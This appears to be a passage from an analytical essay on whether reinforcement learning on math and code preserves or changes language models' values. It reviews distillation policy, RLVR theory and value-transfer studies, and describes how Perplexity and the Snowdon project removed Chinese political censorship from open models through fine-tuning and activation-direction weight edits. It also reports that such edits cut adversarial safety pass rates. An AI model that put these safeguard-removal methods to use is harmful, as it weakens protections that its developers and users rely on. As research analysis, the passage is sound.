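The US response by late 2026 was mostly technical. The three agencies advised AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history, which makes its model's reasoning harder to extract. At that point the government had not put Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List, its trade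 blacklist, for distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass a bill against distillation in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

### Private environments

The strongest evidence against premise 2 comes from tasks that labs keep private. Patel and AJ argue that good data for reinforcement learning is a lasting competitive advantage, and describe labs hiring people with science doctorates to write hard questions and marking criteria. They consider the behaviour of a product's own users, which rivals cannot download, the most valuable data of all.

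*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes how developers build simulated banking websites, with almost every step a customer might take, for models to practise on. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, said in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Chetan Rane, its product head for this work, sees models diverging more than they did a year before, as some labs concentrate on coding, others on business customers and others on consumers.

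Scale AI has an interest in this view because it profits from demand for custom environments. Rane is also talking mainly about skills, but a model trained for accounting and one trained to book concert tickets could be equally ready to state a guess as fact. A supplier that works for several labs may also make their private environments more alike than their secrecy suggests.

If models do diverge in this way, the differences will probably depend more on the company than on the country. All of Rane's examples are choices about which market to serve. An American coding company and a Chinese one could train their models more similarly than two American companies, one selling coding tools and the other a companion app.

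Nationality could still matter for tasks whose correct answer depends on the country. A program can check a sum of primes or a tax calculation, but the tax due on the same income differs between France and Japan. Bank websites, government forms and legal procedures also differ between countries, and a lab whose users mostly live in one country will collect data about that country's habits. Training on such tasks would certainly produce national differences in knowledge. It might also produce differences in disposition, for instance if one country's procedures reward asking an official for permission and another's reward going ahead without it.

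### The same task or the same kind of task

Li and colleagues warn that training runs with the same reinforcement-learning set-up can use different problems, teachers and checkers. A report that two labs both used GRPO on mathematics shows that they trained on the same kind of task, but not whether they used the same tasks.

Training on the same kind of task is enough to push models toward the same broad dispositions. Suppose a Chinese lab and a French lab write entirely separate mathematics problems, and both give a score of zero for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". Guessing then scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, because a guess is sometimes right, so training pushes both models to guess.

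Narrower faults can depend on the exact task. If a public coding dataset contains a test as weak as the Fibonacci one, every lab that uses the dataset will reward the same trick unless it repairs the test. A lab that uses its own well-written tests instead will not reward that trick. Shared datasets could therefore give models from several countries the same unusual fault.

The argument needs only the weaker reading of premise 2, because its conclusion is about broad dispositions. Labs with published recipes mostly satisfy that reading, including those that generate their own tasks, such as DeepSeek. But the labs' rewards must be alike as well as their tasks. JetBrains changed a habit across a whole domain by penalizing "wait" and "hmm", without changing any of the problems. A lab could similarly change how often a model guesses by giving partial credit for "I don't know". The premise describes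 common practice fairly well, but any one lab can easily depart from it.

### If countries separate further

Since 19 November 2026, the US has also required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), safeguards against distillation had already helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

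Chip controls and safeguards against distillation could affect premise 2 in opposite ways. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers because one expensive query to an American model can be reused many times. Chip controls alone would therefore make Chinese labs more dependent on American models' outputs, and so more likely to pick up those models' habits. Effective safeguards against distillation would make Chinese labs rely more on their own tasks and teachers.

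A split in data and models would mostly affect future releases, because governments cannot recall a published algorithm or the problem sets and weights that labs have already downloaded. If NVIDIA stopped publishing its tasks, or Alibaba its weights, developers such as JetBrains and Thomson Reuters would have to find replacements. Labs would then have fewer exact tasks in common with each generation of models, but they would keep training on the same kinds of task for much longer, because any lab can generate new mathematics problems and write tests for code.

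## Does training on math and code leave a model's values where they were?

Premise 3 is that rewards for mathematics and code are value-neutral. A program that checks whether an answer equals 77 contains no opinion about China, but training a model on the program's results could still change the model's values in two ways. First, some attitude might happen to appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. Theory deals well with this possibility. Second, the changes that improve the model's mathematics might also affect its other answers, which only experiments can settle.

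### What a neutral reward does in theory

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out how RLVR would change a model's safety if training reached its best possible result. Their derivation applies equally well to any other trait. It considers one prompt and all the paths r that the model might take in answering it, and uses these quantities:

- p_ref(r) is the probability that the model takes path r before training.
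- g(r) is the probability that path r ends in a correct answer.
- s(r) is the probability that path r shows the trait, such as a patriotic aside.
- β is the strength of the KL penalty.

Training looks for new probabilities p(r) that maximise the success rate minus the penalty:

Σ p(r)·g(r) − β · Σ p(r)·log[p(r)/p_ref(r)]

Setting the derivative for each p(r) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives the best policy:

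p*(r) = p_ref(r)·exp(g(r)/β) / Z

Training multiplies each path's old probability by a weight, w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), then rescales by the constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The weight depends only on how often the path succeeds, so the ratio between the probabilities of two equally successful paths stays the same, whatever else they contain.

After training, the average level of the trait is E[s·w]/E[w], where E is an average over the paths of the original model. Subtracting the original level, E[s], leaves

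change in the trait = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(s, w), is positive if the trait is more common on successful paths, negative if it is less common, and zero if the trait and success are unrelated. Cho and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound on the change, but their best policy implies that it is an equality.

Suppose half of a model's paths succeed, 40% show the trait, and β is 1. A successful path has a weight of e, about 2.72, and a failed one a weight of 1. The average weight is therefore 1.86, and training raises the share of successful paths from 50% to 73%.

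- If the trait appears in 40% of successes and 40% of failures, the covariance is zero and the trait stays at 40%.
- If it appears in 60% of successes and 20% of failures, the covariance is about 0.172. Dividing by 1.86 gives 0.092, so the trait rises from 40% to about 49%.

A β of 1 is a much stronger penalty than labs use. In their training runs, Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter one, and JetBrains and SK Telecom used no penalty. With a β that small, the best policy puts practically all its probability on successful paths, and the trait in the second case would rise to 60%, its rate among the successes. A weaker penalty therefore increases the effect of any correlation between the trait and success, but a truly neutral reward leaves the trait unchanged at any β.

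Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit for rewards that are not neutral. In the example, it allows a change of 46 percentage points when β is 1, five times the actual change. When β is close to zero, it allows 100 points, the largest change possible. Any real guarantee therefore depends on success and the trait being independent, which Cho and colleagues assume but do not measure. That assumption is plausible for opinions about autocracy when the task is a sum about prime numbers, but much less plausible for traits such as persistence or willingness to guess, which can affect whether the model gets the answer right.

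### Why neutral rewards do not bring models together

Training that preserves each model's values also preserves the differences between them. If patriotic asides appear in 40% of one national model's math rollouts and 10% of another's, a reward that neither favors nor penalizes the asides keeps the gap at 30 points.

Even a reward that favours a trait in both models may at first push them further apart. In the second case above, paths with the trait succeed 75% of the time and paths without it a third of the time. If the same is true of both national models and the penalty is negligible, training multiplies the odds of the trait by 75/33.3, or 2.25, in each. The trait goes from 40% to 60% in the first model and from 10% to 20% in the second, so the gap grows from 30 points to 40.

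The models converge later, if at all. If the labs repeat the training four more times, each time with new problems on which the trait is just as useful, the first model reaches about 97% and the second about 86%. The gap shrinks to 11 points because both are approaching the same ceiling. More reinforcement learning can therefore make national models alike in a particular trait, but only if training keeps rewarding that trait over a long period.

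### From mathematics to political answers

The proof applies to each prompt separately. It describes how training on the prime-number question changes the model's answers to that question, but doesn't cover questions outside the mathematics dataset, such as whether China is an autocracy. In the idealised setting, every path on an untrained question gets the same reward, so the model's answers to it do not change. But a real model uses the same parameters to answer both questions, so an update that makes "77" more likely can also alter what the model writes about China. The KL penalty does little to prevent this directly, because labs normally calculate it on the training prompts.

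Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that values can pass between models through mathematics answers. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to agree with the majority survey answers of opposing groups, such as Republicans and Democrats. These teacher models then answered 5,000 questions from each of three task datasets, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller student models on the answers. The students' opinions moved apart, towards those of their respective teachers, although the training data contained no opinion questions. This happened with every dataset, pair of groups and student model tested.

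Some of the students came from the Qwen and OLMo families, so the transfer did not require a shared base model, although the original experiments on hidden traits had largely suggested that it would. The transfer was weakest for the Qwen student. Transfer between model families makes it harder to assume that a mathematics dataset written by a foreign model is free of foreign values.

It is weaker evidence about RLVR, because the students learned by imitating another model. In RLVR a model learns from its own rollouts, so any values hidden in them would already be its own, and training on them could help preserve those values. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, but they rewarded the model for matching survey answers, so they did not test a neutral reward.

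Longer reasoning could also affect the values a model expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models' answers with and without written reasoning, using ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Reasoning changed the values that every tested model expressed, with the largest rises in hedonism and achievement. If RLVR teaches a model to reason at length, and the model also does so on political questions, its answers might shift even though no reward favoured a political view.

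### Safety before and after training

Cho and colleagues tested their theory on refusals of harmful requests. They used 1,418 prompts in five sets, on subjects such as hate speech and physical danger. All the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that the researchers or other teams had trained on mathematics or code. One automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another classified it as harmful or not.

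On average, RLVR lowered the harm score by 0.02 and the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points. Two models trained with SFT on worked reasoning became much less safe, as the score rose by 0.83 and the share by 25 points. This comparison is rough because other teams had built the two SFT models with different data.

The average also hides changes in opposite directions. The following table gives the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails, which has 1,000 prompts and is by far the largest of the five sets.

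| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on math (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on math (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on math (GRPO) | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code (GRPO) | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on math (GRPO) | 14.3% | 17.1% |
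| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on math (GRPO) | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on reasoning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on reasoning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a mathematics model that had answered most harmful requests to begin with. The Instruct models better show what happens to values a lab has deliberately trained, because Alibaba had already taught them to follow instructions and refuse some requests. They got slightly worse or barely changed, except for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose harmful answers rose by more than half, too much to be sampling noise. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also treats the loss of safety during reasoning training as a problem serious enough to need a repair method.

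RLVR still did far less damage than SFT in these tests, but the average does not prove that each model was unchanged.

### One model trained in two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward for the correct final answer. The other learned by SFT from a larger Qwen model's solutions, after the researchers had removed the wrong ones.

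Both copies became much better at mathematics. On the MATH500 test, the base model scored 60.4%, the reinforcement-learning copy 87.8% and the SFT copy 85.0%. On two tests of other abilities, the reinforcement-learning copy scored slightly higher than the base model, while the SFT copy scored far lower. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the base model scored 69.2%, the reinforcement-learning copy 70.0% and the SFT copy 42.3%. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises made-up information, the scores were 35.7%, 40.7% and 2.3% respectively.

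This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics does not wreck a model's other abilities, but it does change them. The reinforcement-learning copy's score on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts, rose from 10.0% to 28.2% without any conversational training. If mathematics training can affect conversational question answering, it might also change a model's political answers, even though they have nothing to do with mathematics.

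Huan and colleagues also measured how far each copy's internal activity had moved from the base model's. On mathematics, the shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for SFT. On tasks that need little reasoning, which most resemble ordinary conversation, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. The difference between the two methods was clearer in the copies' outputs, where KL divergence from the base model was much lower after reinforcement learning than after SFT. None of the tests covered moral or political values.

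### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for this difference. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, again comparing GRPO with SFT. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They repeated the training under dozens of settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well, then tested older abilities such as common sense, factual knowledge and coding. The SFT models lost more of these abilities as they improved at the new task, while the GRPO models lost very little.

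The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. In the language models, this distance explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

A smaller experiment with images shows why the distance differs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones, and counted any even label as correct for an even digit, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 2, 4 or 8. SFT pushed the network towards one arbitrary choice among the correct labels, even if it had rarely chosen that label before. Reinforcement learning strengthened whichever correct labels the network already tended to produce, so the network moved less and forgot less about a second task, classifying pictures of clothing. The KL distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment.

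The researchers then built SFT labels that were as close as possible to the network's original behaviour, and training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The benefit therefore comes from staying close to the starting model, which reinforcement learning tends to do because it trains on the model's own attempts.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified class of models, that this kind of training finds the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. This policy, which Cho's formula also gives as β approaches zero, drops the failures and keeps the successes in their original proportions. Real networks do not meet all the conditions of the proof, but the experimental results are consistent with its conclusion.

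This supports the view that training on math and code preserves a model's values, but the explanation isn't specific to math. If a lab rewarded approved political answers in the same way, its model would also tend to stay close to its starting point and keep its other abilities. That tendency is therefore as useful to a government that wants to train national values into a model as to one that wants to leave its values alone. The old tasks in the experiment mostly tested ability, so it is still an assumption that opinions survive as well as skills do.

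### How many parameters change

Another argument for preservation is that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a model's parameters. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5–30% of the parameters had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were the same after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The small share of changed parameters does not by itself show that a model's values stayed the same.

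Later work undermines that conclusion, because much of the effect comes from rounding. Labs often store parameters in bfloat16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this number format cannot record an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the parameter's size. For a parameter of 0.5, a change of less than about 0.002 is lost. Reinforcement learning uses small steps to stay stable, so many of its updates fall below this threshold. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the model performed identically, but no parameters stayed unchanged.

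Reinforcement learning still makes smaller changes than SFT in the usual format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the measurement with a method designed for bfloat16 and found 36–92% of parameters unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after SFT. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that more parameters change as training continues, which matters for an argument about what happens when labs do more reinforcement learning.

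A more basic objection to counting parameters is that a model's behavior can change even if most of them stay the same. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern in preference optimization, which labs use to change how a model behaves. It left 81% of parameters unchanged in one Llama-based model and 95% in a larger one. If changing so few parameters is enough to teach a model new preferences, it is also enough to disturb old ones. In the digit experiment, the size of the parameter changes predicted forgetting much less well than the change in the network's outputs did.

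### The animal-compassion study

The nearest controlled test of a trained value concerns compassion for animals. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had received extra mid-training on 3,000 artificial documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes such documents as resembling institutional reports. They repeatedly associate concern for animals with competent institutions and helpful AI systems, but never order the model to care about animals. Compassion for animals is a reasonable stand-in for a national value because a developer can add it on purpose and ordinary post-training rarely reinforces it.

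Seawell and colleagues then trained copies of the model on either general helpfulness data or code. They tested the copies with ANIMA, a set of questions that raise animal welfare indirectly. In one, a farmer asks for help dealing with several hundred wild horses. A judging model checks whether the answer considers, for example, the animals' capacity to suffer. The scores below are for the same 30 English questions.

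| Later training | Data | What set the reward | ANIMA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 60.2% |
| SFT | 5,000 helpfulness examples | None | 35.7% |
| SFT | 5,000 code examples | None | 65.2% |
| GRPO | 1,500 helpfulness prompts | A reward model | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 1,500 code prompts | A reward model | 30.3% |

The SFT results fit premise 3 well. Code training left compassion roughly unchanged, since the five-point rise is within the range of chance, while helpfulness training removed much of it. The helpfulness model gave the farmer instructions for culling the horses and the cost per head. The code model's answer also included a recommendation to consider a cull, but it covered the ethics and listed fertility control and relocation as alternatives. The difference between the two models persisted in other languages, even though all the later training was in English.

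The GRPO experiment did not use a verifiable reward, so its results don't contradict the premise about RLVR, even though reinforcement learning on code halved the original score. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on human preferences, scored the answers, and no program ran the code or checked it against tests. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a learned reward model scores code.

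A reward model used as a judge can have value biases of its own. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models and found that their preferences depended on their base model. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion (connection with others). The difference remained even when the preference data and training were identical. A lab that replaces a test suite with a foreign reward model could therefore import some of that model's preferences.

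Seawell and colleagues give two reasons why GRPO, with less than a third of the data, scored lower than SFT. They argue that reinforcement learning changes behaviour more per example, and that both reward models had learned from human preferences that ignore animal welfare, so compassionate answers received no extra reward. They did not test either explanation separately. The first is hard to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less than SFT does.

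The GRPO models may also have become worse at answering questions in general, which would have lowered their compassion scores too. On MORU, a broader test of moral reasoning in English, Malay and Hindi, they scored 26–28%, while the SFT models scored 51–52%. Unlike the GRPO runs, the SFT runs had a rule that stopped training once the model no longer improved on held-out examples.

Even the SFT comparison has weaknesses. The helpfulness dataset contains errors and poorly written answers. The model trained on it also scored only 22% on ANIMA's control questions, compared with 56% for the starting model, so part of the loss may have nothing to do with compassion. And because the experiment had no third kind of training data, it cannot show whether code is unusually harmless or helpfulness data is unusually harmful.

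Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that a model trained on 3,000 documents scored 77% on ANIMA, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers, but that this advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. A national developer could use far more documents, which might make its model's values last longer.

### Political values before and after RLVR

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of mathematics and code RLVR on a model's political or national values. Bhatia and colleagues tracked value drift during SFT and preference optimization. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) come close in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They measured models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88 with the positions in the training data. The pattern was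 already present in most base models and persisted through later stages. But they did not analyse OLMo 3's reinforcement-learning data, because it consists mainly of mathematics and code. This is sensible for a study of political text, but it leaves out the stage that premise 3 is about.

OLMo 3's developers released a copy of the model after each training stage, and other researchers have used them to measure related traits. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked the 7-billion-parameter version to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They called a choice biased if the model gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts. The share of biased choices rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after preference optimization and 51.5% after RLVR.

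Most of these preferences were shallow: they disappeared when the researchers put the same question in an everyday setting. Deep preferences, which survived the change of setting, rose only from 10.8% after SFT to 12.6% after RLVR. The study suggests that RLVR makes a model more repetitive without giving it many firm new preferences. If political answers behave the same way, two national models could each express the view they already favoured more consistently, which would widen the gap between their answers without changing which view either model favours.

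*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a trait closer to moral values, the preference for a harmless option over a harmful one. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Instruct, this preference rose sharply during preference optimization. RLVR then left it unchanged in one test format but raised it further in another. Whether RLVR appears to preserve a value may therefore depend on how the researcher tests for it.

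Much of the missing experiment would be inexpensive to run. Ceron and colleagues use 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Researchers could give the same statements to the versions of OLMo 3 from just before and just after RLVR, which would test whether one American model keeps its values. To test for convergence, they would need to take two models with different national values, train both further on the same mathematics problems, and measure their values along the way.

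## How small is value-specific training, and how much does it change?

Premise 4 is that value-specific training is small and shallow. Counting examples or GPU-hours can show whether it is small. Whether it is shallow depends on how much of a model's behaviour the training changes and how easily later training can undo it.

### What governments require

China has the best-known legal requirement. In August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China enacted provisional measures that require content from generative AI services to align with "socialist core values". According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and companies could misuse alignment methods, the measures prohibit content that threatens national unity or social stability, incites people to overturn the socialist system, or harms the nation's image.

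TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, turned these principles into tests. Providers had to write at least 2,000 test questions and check a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% of which had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer covered subjects such as China's political system, culture and history, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail. A national standard with similar rules replaced TC260-003 in November 2025.

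These rules apply to what a service produces and leave the training method largely to the lab. A company could meet much of the requirement with a filter between the model and the user, without changing the model's values. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell filtering from training if a company keeps its model's weights private. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, and other groups have reduced its political refusals by retraining them. At least some of R1's censorship must therefore have been in the weights.

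Other national projects can choose their own values. *Living constitutions* (2026), which uses Denmark as its example, proposes that a national programme write down its norms in a "constitution" and build them into the model in post-training. The programme would repeatedly test, criticise and revise the document with people of differing views. The paper argues that a country without such a document has to accept the values of the leading AI companies.

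A lab can add values at almost any stage. It can select the documents for pre-training, add synthetic ones in mid-training, write example answers for SFT, choose which answers win in preference optimization, or edit the weights directly. It can also use reinforcement learning with a model as the judge. Ceron and colleagues found that the political positions of most base models resemble those in their training data, so post-training usually starts from a model that already has political leanings.

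### When models take on values

Bhatia and colleagues tested models repeatedly during post-training to see when their values changed. They started from the base versions of Llama 3, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion. The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The questions came from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. The researchers kept only those that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and left out factual ones, such as what the current immigration rate is.

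At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged the results. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand, and agreement was 92%.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15. The datasets differed in the same way, with about 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive.

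This result is awkward for premise 4 because neither dataset is value-specific. Their creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the examples also conveyed stances. A count of value-specific training would therefore exclude both datasets. Two national models could differ because their developers used different chat data, even if neither developer tried to teach a national view.

Preference optimization came next, and Bhatia and colleagues compared three algorithms. One was PPO, which trains a separate reward model first. Another was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs of answers directly by minimising

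loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π the model in training and π_ref the model before this stage. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The third algorithm, SimPO, is similar but has no reference model.

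Preference training on two standard datasets mostly preserved the stances that models had learned in SFT. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took much the same position and differed in style or length. If both answers support immigration, DPO makes one more likely and the other less likely, with little net effect on support for immigration. They describe the drift as minimal to none, but this understates some of their results. On climate change, for example, support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

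For the next dataset, a larger Qwen model wrote two answers that clearly disagreed, one supportive and one opposing, to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. DPO was less effective in the other direction, moving the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration, a stance that had been rare after SFT.

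PPO changed support for immigration by no more than 0.02 in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to its KL penalty, and the model moved further when they weakened the penalty. Although GRPO derives from PPO, the result may not hold for RLVR, which they did not test, and JetBrains and SK Telecom used no KL penalty. They also measured stances in short answers from small models, which may not reflect dispositions in large ones. They cite a 2026 forum post by Engels and colleagues that offers some support for the pattern in a larger system, attributing the safety properties of Google's Gemini mainly to SFT.

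### R1 1776

Retraining a model is the quickest way to find out whether its value training is easy to undo. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company trained the model on about 40,000 prompts about them. It reported that the model's reasoning ability was almost unchanged.

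*Six misconceptions about large language models* describes two ways outside groups have changed R1. Some fine-tune it on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid, as Perplexity did. Others find the parameters most closely associated with censorship and remove them. Both methods reduce political refusals and largely preserve the model's other abilities.

But in the original R1, a sensitive question inside a longer prompt could make the model stop reasoning step by step. The political training therefore affected how the model worked through a problem as well as what it said about Tiananmen Square. The paper rejects the idea that R1's censorship is a superficial layer over a neutral model.

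A later test also suggests that retraining suppressed the censorship in R1 1776 without erasing it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues examined the model's 70-billion-parameter version. Their attempts to bring back the censorship failed on the ordinary version, but a compressed copy, which stores the same parameters in a less precise number format, again gave refusals in line with Chinese government positions.

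### How Snowdon changed a Chinese model

Snowdon is a more recent and much better documented case. It is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B from the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab, which Thomson Reuters runs with Imperial College London. According to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, Thomson Reuters built its legal model, Thomson, from Snowdon. The lab describes the method in *Cheap and Effective Re-Alignment of Frontier Models through Capability-Preserving Model Steering* and summarises the paper in its *Publications*.

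The hosting company FriendliAI's website has a detailed model card for a smaller Snowdon, built from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The card defines the target behaviour as refusals, denials of documented facts and formulaic deflections that appear on some political subjects but not on comparable ones elsewhere. To find this behaviour, experts compiled 866 topics on Chinese politics, society and foreign relations. The team turned them into 3,934 sensitive prompts and paired these with 3,934 neutral ones.

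The first step edits the model's weights without any training on example answers. As Chen and colleagues explain, the team records the model's internal activity just before it starts to answer each prompt. Subtracting the neutral average from the sensitive average gives a direction, v, that is associated with the unwanted behaviour. The team then changes a weight matrix W by adding b(vᵀW), where b is a vector that satisfies vᵀb = −λ. This gives

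vᵀW_new = (1 − λ) · vᵀW

With λ = 1, that part of the model no longer writes anything along v. Many choices of b meet the condition. The simplest is −λv, but it may disturb activity that matters for other tasks. Snowdon's developers estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each coordinate and put more of the correction where sensitivity is low.

Suppose there are only two coordinates, v is (0.71, 0.71), and the sensitivities are 4 and 1. The simple edit changes both coordinates by −0.71. Multiplying each squared change by its sensitivity and adding the results gives a predicted disturbance of 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5, or 2.5. An edit of −0.28 and −1.13 removes the same amount along v with a predicted disturbance of about 1.6. In the lab's tests, this second kind of edit reached the same level of realignment as the simple edit with 51–80% less KL divergence from the original model.

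The second step is one pass of DPO. The preferred answers follow the Public AI Constitution, a document based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Experts corrected some of the model's own answers to fit the constitution, and three other open models rewrote more of them. A judging model removed rewrites that refused or deflected. Snowdon's developers chose what would count as balanced, so the model has a different set of values rather than none.

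### What the change cost

Chen and colleagues report that the large Snowdon took 210 GPU-hours, about 21 for the weight edit and 189 for DPO. That would be about 0.24% of the 87,842 GPU-hours used for Thomson's final training run. At about $5 per GPU-hour, the price implied by the cost of Thomson's run, Snowdon's computation would have cost little more than $1,000.

That figure may leave out some of the work. The developers allowed 201 trials in their search for a good edit, but the cost table lists a single "trial". If each trial took 21 GPU-hours, the search would have needed about 4,300, and the total would be roughly $23,000. Staff time probably cost far more. The Next Web quotes the company's technology chief as saying a joint team adapted Qwen over several months.

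Either total is tiny compared with the model's original training. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba had pre-trained it on as many tokens as JetBrains used for Mellum 2, pre-training would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations. Chen and colleagues report 5.1 × 10²⁰ for Snowdon, around 0.05% of that, so "small" in premise 4 is clearly right for this model.

### What the change did

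The table compares the large Snowdon with the Qwen model it came from. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 |
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 |
| Long legal tasks with tools | 70.6 | 56.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 |
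| Adversarial safety tests | 95.9 | 78.8 |

The political change is large, and mathematics performance did not decline. The stable average understates the losses on other tasks because it includes the political neutrality score. Without that score, the average falls from 74.0 to 73.1. Without the unexplained jump on long documents as well, it falls from 74.9 to 73.1. The overall loss is still modest, but it is concentrated in a few areas, such as long legal tasks.

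Safety is the most serious of them. The lab's summary reports that realignment lowered the score by only 0.8 percentage points on a test of whether the model refuses unsafe requests. For the smaller Snowdon, FriendliAI reports a fall from 98.5% to 97.8%, compared with 73.2% for a simple edit of equal strength. But on a larger set of 11,167 adversarial tests, the large model's pass rate fell by 10 to 30 points in four broad areas: reliability of information (94.7% to 65.2%), harmful content (93.4% to 74.8%), political viewpoints (97.8% to 72.4%) and, in the mode without written reasoning, professional boundaries (99.0% to 88.3%).

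The fall in the score on political viewpoints seems to contradict the rise in neutrality. Part of the reason may be the judge, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chen and colleagues did not compare its grades with human ones. If it is politically biased, it might give an answer a lower grade for the very change that Snowdon's developers wanted. Political bias could not easily explain the fall in the reliability of information, which was tested with invented facts and unverifiable claims.

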